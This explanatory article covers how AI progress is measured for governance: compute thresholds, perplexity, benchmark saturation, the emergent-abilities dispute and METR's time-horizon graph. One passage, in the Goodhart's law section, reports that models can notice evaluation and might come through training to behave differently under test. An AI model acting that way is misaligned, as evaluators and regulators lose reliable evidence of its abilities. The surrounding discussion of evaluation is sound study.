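# Performance metrics and discrete milestones as measures of AI progress and triggers for governance

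## Metrics, milestones, thresholds and triggers

Governments, companies and forecasters track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with metrics and milestones. A metric is a number that people can measure repeatedly and that changes gradually as AI systems improve. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A milestone is an event or new ability that has either appeared or not, and that people can recognise without a scale, such as the first proof of a famous mathematical conjecture by an AI. Laws, company policies and proposals for slowing AI development use both to trigger duties, so a badly chosen indicator can bring a rule into force long before anyone needs it, or after the damage is done.

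A threshold is the point on a metric, or the described ability, at which a rule requires something to change. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that above this threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Setting a threshold like this creates a milestone on a continuous scale. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^25 operations and one trained with 1.01 × 10^25 could be almost impossible to tell apart in use, but the law presumes systemic risk only for the second.

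A trigger is whatever sets off a governance action. When a company notifies the Commission because its model has passed 10^25 operations, the crossed threshold is the trigger. An accident, a milestone or an official's judgement that action is needed can also be a trigger, even if the rule names something else.

Many thresholds in AI companies' own policies describe abilities rather than set numbers. They rest on the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release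 the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether or when models will gain the ability can accept the same commitment. A sceptic who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

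### Where the numbers come from

Developers build a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, in stages. Pretraining comes first. The model receives a vast body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the token that really came next more probable. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the pretraining loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are those probabilities for a text of T tokens, then

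loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, called the loss or log-perplexity, is 1.39. The perplexity is 4, which means that on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Each can be calculated from the other, so Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, treats them as one metric in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calculates the same average with base-2 logarithms, which gives the number of bits per token that someone with the model would need to store the text without losing anything.

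Developers measure loss on text that the model has not seen, since a model could otherwise do well by memorising. Even then, a low loss does not guarantee accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. In a made-up example, model A always gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, so its top choice is never correct, yet its perplexity is 2.2. Model B gives the correct token 0.99 four times out of five and 0.001 the fifth time. Its top choice is correct 80% of the time, but its perplexity is worse, at 4.0, because perplexity is calculated from an average of logarithms, in which a few confident mistakes weigh heavily.

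Post-training covers the later stages of training, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants during post-training, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. Pretraining loss therefore misses a large source of improvement. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

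Researchers measure what a finished model can do with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a protocol for running and scoring them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how benchmark scores help to identify systems that may need stronger safeguards. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from astronomy to law. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

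*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models tie at a low level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may pull ahead. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. On a test of 10,000 questions with a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%, the index is about 0.78, which counts as high. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, 14 of them very high, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures.

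A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or extra training. A hurried tester can miss dangerous capabilities that a more patient one would find.

### False alarms, missed alarms and Goodhart's law

An indicator gives a false alarm when it signals an ability or danger that is absent, and misses an alarm when it fails to signal a danger that is present. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes how each can happen. A model may pass a test of dangerous knowledge because it memorised similar questions from the web, which is a false alarm. An alarm may be missed when a model fails the test because the testers elicited its abilities poorly, and someone with better prompts finds the ability after release.

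Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A low compute threshold catches many harmless models, while a high one misses some risky models, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that nobody knows well where the risk begins. For dangerous abilities, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with protections starting when tests suggest that an ability is near rather than when it has clearly arrived. A buffer makes missed alarms rarer but false alarms more common. That is a sensible trade if the danger is a weapon of mass destruction and the protections cause some months of delay, but a poor one if the protections are expensive and the danger is slight.

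These errors can happen even when everyone measures in good faith, but Goodhart's law concerns what happens once people have a reason to move the number. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote that wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and argue that the law covers several distinct failures. Cheating is one, but a metric can also stop working because people pushed it beyond the range in which it tracked anything useful.

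In a famous case of cheating that came to light in 2015, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test ended. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) uses the case to describe two risks in AI testing. A developer could build a system that behaves differently under test, or a model could come to do so through training, without instructions from anyone. There is already direct evidence that advanced models can notice when someone is evaluating them. Mundane failures are more common. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data, and after leaks like that it is hard to know how much of a rising score is ability and how much is familiarity with the test. Gasser and colleagues conclude that every measure becomes less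 reliable under enough pressure and that major evaluation frameworks should carry an expiry date. The first claim is strong, but the record of benchmarks gives little reason to plan on exceptions.

### What makes an indicator useful

Six qualities matter when someone has to act on an indicator: how much warning it gives, how precise it is, how closely it is linked to real harm, how easily rival parties can agree on it and verify it, how hard it is to game, and how strongly it motivates people.

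The criteria for a good metric can conflict, as training compute shows. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, which gives plenty of warning. It is easy to calculate, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. It is also fairly hard to game, since a company that cuts compute to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. But compute is only loosely linked to harm. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call it a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, and want it used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are more closely linked to harm, but they are harder to run and come later.

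Precise metrics can also mislead. A benchmark gives a score to one decimal place, but Lee observes that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks that are easy to mark, while much real work depends on other people and has no agreed standard of success. The score may therefore measure something slightly different from what matters. Gasser and colleagues stress another problem with combining many tests into one score, which is that the total can rise while a model becomes more capable and less safe.

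Milestones are coarser than metrics because each records only whether something has happened. Some are easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof that other people can check line by line. With others, such as "human-level AI", people can keep disagreeing about whether they have been reached. A proof is hard to fake, but a company can concentrate on one famous problem and solve it sooner than its general progress would suggest.

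Milestones seem to move people more than continuous metrics do, and the best evidence comes from climate research. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 799 people saw data on the winters of a fictional town. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures. Others saw whether the local lake had frozen each year, with the strength of the trend matched. On a ten-point scale, people who saw temperatures rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 on average, and those who saw the lake record rated it at 7.5. The gap appeared again with data from real lakes. In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the yes-or-no record believed it contained a sudden shift, against 56% for temperatures, and they agreed more closely on the year. The researchers had generated both sets of data with a constant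 rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift. The experiments did not measure effects on votes or budgets, and they were not about AI. Still, the results suggest that yes-or-no events can alarm people more than a curve with the same trend, partly by creating a false impression of sudden change.

### A limit five months away

Metrics should be most useful for giving advance warning. Suppose that several companies have agreed on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The best model scores 174, the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and the companies have promised not to go past 180 until they have better safeguards. Dividing the remaining 6 points by 14 points a year gives them about five months of warning.

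Now let growth double, or let the score be wrong by 3 points in either direction.

| True score today | Growth per year | Time until 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | 14 points | 5.1 months |
| 174 | 28 points | 2.6 months |
| 177 | 14 points | 2.6 months |
| 171 | 14 points | 7.7 months |
| 177 | 28 points | 1.3 months |
| 171 | 28 points | 3.9 months |

Both disturbances are plausible. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a real index of this kind has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and one model's score of 154 had a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

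At this distance an error of 3 points matters as much as a doubling of speed, but further out it matters less. If the limit stood at 216, three years away at the old pace, a doubling would bring it forward by eighteen months, while the 3-point error would still move the date by only two and a half months. Someone planning years ahead should therefore worry mostly about the growth rate, and someone close to the limit about the measurement. With a reading of 178 and a possible error of 3, the companies may already have broken their promise. They could hold themselves to 177 instead, a numerical version of Karnofsky's buffer that gives up about two and a half months of progress at the old pace. Although the trend is smooth, the best score changes only when a stronger model appears, so a single model may pass the limit by raising the score from 176 to 183 in one step.

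A milestone such as "first proof of a named conjecture by an AI" is easy to recognize: mathematicians notice it at once, and newspapers can explain it in a sentence. Nobody has to trust an index or argue over a 3-point difference. But unlike a metric, a milestone doesn't measure progress along the way, so nobody can calculate the time remaining from the rate of progress. Forecasters can guess at a date, but they can't measure whether the proof is a week or ten years away.

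The index or the loss could provide the missing advance warning if people knew which abilities to expect at a given value, but nobody yet has a reliable table for this. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment on the release by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that not one person on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which value.

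## The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly

A table matching loss or index values to abilities would be possible only if abilities followed those metrics consistently, and researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would therefore not predict such an ability.

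Wei and colleagues plotted published scores against training compute. On a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Scores for Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with roughly 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 scored much higher.

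Experts had already drawn the wrong conclusion from flat scores once. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general design trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The amount of compute at which an ability appears also varies. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, or weights, beat chance where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had failed, possibly because its training data was better.

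### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer takes ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
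|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

When the reliability of each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the chance of a fully correct answer grows more than fivefold. Researchers who give credit only for perfect answers will therefore see a sudden rise, while those who count wrong steps will see steady progress. Small tests make the rise look even sharper. A model with p = 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, and a reader could easily conclude that it lacked the ability.

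The same argument applies to tokens. If the loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as models grow, then the chance of getting each token right, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly, and the chance of getting all L tokens right is roughly p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on successive tokens are not independent, but the approximation produces curves much like the published ones.

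They tested the idea by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, ability seemed to jump with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, ability improved gradually. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models gave perfect answers more often than chance. This is strong evidence about arithmetic, because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

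"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified there appeared under just two scores. Exact string match gives one point if the answer matches the target perfectly and zero otherwise. Multiple choice grade gives one point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise. This pattern suggests that the scoring produces the jumps but doesn't prove it, because two very common scores would account for many of the jumps even if scoring had nothing to do with them. The paper also re-scored tasks on which one model, LaMDA, had seemed to jump. It used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the true answer, and the jumps disappeared.

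Finally, they deliberately produced sudden jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of such jumps. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but a new score, the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, rose abruptly. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits when they gave credit only if every image in a set was classified correctly.

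These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules create all of them. The paper makes this distinction and says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggesting that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from the loss at what model size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that many jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks a category, so there are no intermediate steps to earn partial credit.

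### Ability plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for a better measure to plot task scores against. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a larger one trained on less if their losses matched.

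On eight of the task sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. On these, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9), then rose gradually rather than jumping. Anyone who tested only models with losses above 2.2 would have seen no progress on these four.

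Du and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the bend by re-scoring the two exams with the probability that models gave to the correct option. The bend remained. The Brier score did improve before the bend, but they argue that this did not reflect greater ability. Consider a four-option test on which each letter is correct equally often. A model that always answers A with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model appears much more capable, though neither picks the correct option more often than chance. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the tasks that Schaeffer's group had re-scored, which would restore the jump. This result is less secure than their own experiments because they had to assume how Schaeffer's group had scaled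 the scores.

The result gives some support to the idea, which OpenAI has also put forward, that new abilities appear at certain loss values. But it doesn't provide a threshold that a rule could use. Du and colleagues found the 2.2 figure by looking back at models they had already trained, and they warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, so another company's model could reach the same ability at a different loss.

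Even with a good axis, benchmark scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced the problem to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. For example, if a model's probability for the correct option rises from 0.03 to 0.06 while its probability for one wrong option rises from 0.02 to 0.08, its answer changes from right to wrong even though it has become better at predicting the correct text. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer with the other options, the correlation was that strong for only about 40%. Using the Brier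 score instead of accuracy did not restore predictability, which limits the remedy that Schaeffer's group had offered a year earlier.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. Du's group had avoided that problem by training every model on the same text, but a regulator comparing rival companies' models can't do that.

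In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) accept that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even across changes in size and design, if developers hold the training data fixed. They add that people often cannot tell in advance which abilities those will be. Loss is therefore useful for comparing a company's new model with its last one, but much less useful for predicting what a model with record-low loss will be able to do.

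### Luck in training, and early warning

Two models that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights among other things, can also end up with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. The groups remained distinct under a continuous error score, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause the split.

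As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A company that trains one model at each size may see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability required the larger size, even though another run at the smaller size could have produced it. There was a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most did. If one model doesn't show a dangerous ability in a safety test, that is therefore only weak evidence that others of its size are harmless.

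Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but every model at the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct next token jumped between consecutive saved versions of a model. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability, a result that a scoring rule cannot explain.

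Abrupt changes can still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability to do it appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, they could in some cases predict whether models built with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without the extra training.

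In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when an ability would appear during a training run. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A simpler circuit, which looks back at the previous token, forms first. Induction appeared about 975 training steps after this circuit reached a set strength, which gave a warning of roughly 15% of the run. Howe used half of the runs to set a range around this forecast, and induction appeared within that range in all 15 remaining runs. The best possible rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because the loss dropped only as induction appeared.

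Howe then tried to make the forecast fail by using an artificial language in which the simpler circuit was useful for another reason. The alarm went off in all ten runs designed to prevent induction from developing. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required a slight improvement in the model's behaviour. The method is promising, but it works only for abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know, and Howe tested forecasts only on small models.

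As of late 2026, the evidence partly supports both sides. Schaeffer's group showed that all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated many of the original jumps, most clearly in arithmetic. Later experiments found bends and jumps that remained under finer scoring, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best. Almost all of it concerns pretraining, so little can be inferred from it about abilities that models gain afterwards through reinforcement learning.

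### When every step has to succeed

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under a yes-or-no score but gradually under a finer one. For someone worried about harm, the answer depends on how the harm happens. If making a weapon takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the result, partial success is of little use to the attacker. A sharp rise in the yes-or-no score is then a real rise in danger, even if performance on each step improved gradually.

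This reply is good, but it assumes that the attacker has only one try. At p = 0.80, a single attempt works 11% of the time. If attempts are independent and easy to repeat and check, ten of them give about a 68% chance of at least one success. An expert who can correct the model's mistakes may succeed with an even less reliable model. The model could therefore become dangerous well before it can reliably complete the whole task on its own.

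Suppose a rule requires stronger protections once a model completes a dangerous ten-step task half the time. If the steps are equally reliable, the model reaches that limit when it completes each step about 93% of the time. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% therefore crosses the limit, because it raises success on the whole task from 35% to 60%. A regulator who sees only the step score may think little of that change, while one who sees only the whole-task score may be surprised by a rise they could have predicted from the step score. It makes sense to measure both, tying the protections to the whole-task score and using the step score as an early warning.

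The warning also depends on reporting each step separately. If a model performs nine steps with 99% reliability and the tenth with only 10%, its average is 90%, but it completes the task just 9% of the time. If the next model performs the tenth step as reliably as the others, its success rate would rise to 90%. Separate scores would show that the first model was only one step away from this jump, which the average would hide.

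## METR's time horizon graph

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. In March 2025 it published a graph that plots leading models' 50% time horizons on software tasks against their release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds. By November 2026 the best models had horizons of about a human working week.

METR counts a run as a success only if the model completes the whole task. This kind of all-or-nothing scoring can make arithmetic skills seem to appear suddenly. METR still gets a fairly smooth trend because its tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, so a slightly better model starts to succeed at slightly longer tasks. This works only while some tasks are too hard for the best model, and METR has struggled to write such tasks fast enough.

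### Timing people and testing models

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. The 66 shortest are single actions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to around 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

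METR got these times mostly from professionals with about five years of relevant experience, and paid bonuses for success and speed. It collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives slow outliers less weight than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths themselves.

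Each model then attempted every task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and write code. An automatic scorer marked the result, and where a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at roughly human level. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

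The formula does not include the time the model itself takes. In a METR note written nine months after the paper, one of its main authors listed among the common misreadings the idea that a model with a five-hour horizon works alone for five hours. When such a model completes a task that takes a person five hours, it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

### An example with four tasks

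Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of four tasks.

| Time a person needs | Successful runs out of 8 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 7 | 7 to 1 |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 hours | 2 | 1 to 3 |

A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits these results almost perfectly. When β is 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so tripling the length of a task cuts the odds to a third. The 50% horizon is one hour. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be a quarter as long, and the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the horizon is about 36 seconds.

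Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Epoch AI extended the same curve and estimated a 99% horizon of less than a minute, which helps explain why a model with a one-hour 50% horizon had not taken over writing emails.

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, though. The METR note estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Even the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, since both come from a single curve with two parameters. A model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because the curve becomes flatter.

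The curve compares separate tasks of different lengths rather than following a model through one long task, so it does not by itself show that a model works well for an hour and then fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that this reading requires an extra assumption, roughly that the first part of a long task is like a short task, and reports that the assumption failed in a controlled test.

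### From an hour to a working week

Across 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months (95% interval: 171 to 249 days). If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Models from 2024 alone suggested a faster doubling, about every three months, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

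By then METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which kept 155 of the old tasks, dropped 15 and added 73. The change narrowed the uncertainty in its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

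On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its main results, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

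A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while one every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. The endpoints fit the faster pace. Going from 59 minutes to about 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, and the two publications are 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. This check is rough because the tasks changed in between. If this pace continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month around the middle of 2027, well before the range in the original paper.

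METR's original method fitted a separate slope, β, for each model, and a METR researcher later tried a single β for all of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested both versions on results held back from the fitting, and the shared β predicted better on 11 of 12 measures.

Nguyen and Fithian then dropped another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, and compared that with how long people took. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the apparent progress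 after it required little improvement in the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth overall has been exponential.

### Work that needs judgement

Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, so METR's November update also tested work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

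Earlier evaluations had found similar weaknesses. In June 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On an open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information (METR, 2026). METR later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development (METR, 2026).

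It is hard to tell from this how far away the models are. "None useful" is another all-or-nothing score, so repeated zeros give little warning of when the first useful evaluation will come.

The 2025 paper used a finer measure, in which Kwa and colleagues gave most of the longer tasks a point for each of 16 features that make real work messy, such as a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. After accounting for task length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Yet models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. If that pattern holds for research, poor judgement delays automation but does not prevent it. The evidence doesn't show whether it does, because no task scored above 8, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

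### Too few long tasks

In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, explains why the interval is so wide. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Researchers locate the 50% point by finding the task length at which successes give way to failures. When a model fails at very few tasks, curves that cross 50% at 8 hours and at 50 hours may fit the results almost equally well.

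By June, METR could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities even with 38 of its hardest software tasks. The public graph gained no new points between Claude Mythos in May and the November update, Nguyen and Fithian write, so it did not change during the summer when slowing down AI became front-page news in the United States.

METR had to use other evidence to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and on background knowledge of earlier models. It ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. This reliance on Anthropic makes the metric less useful for an agreement between rivals, because part of the graph's value was that an outside group could produce it without trusting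 a company's claims.

The human times are another weak point, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take people eight hours or more, and had to estimate the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much such problems matter. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the times were too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

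This makes sense, because an error that doubles every horizon raises the whole line by one doubling without changing its slope. The METR note likewise stands by the long-run trend, though its author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

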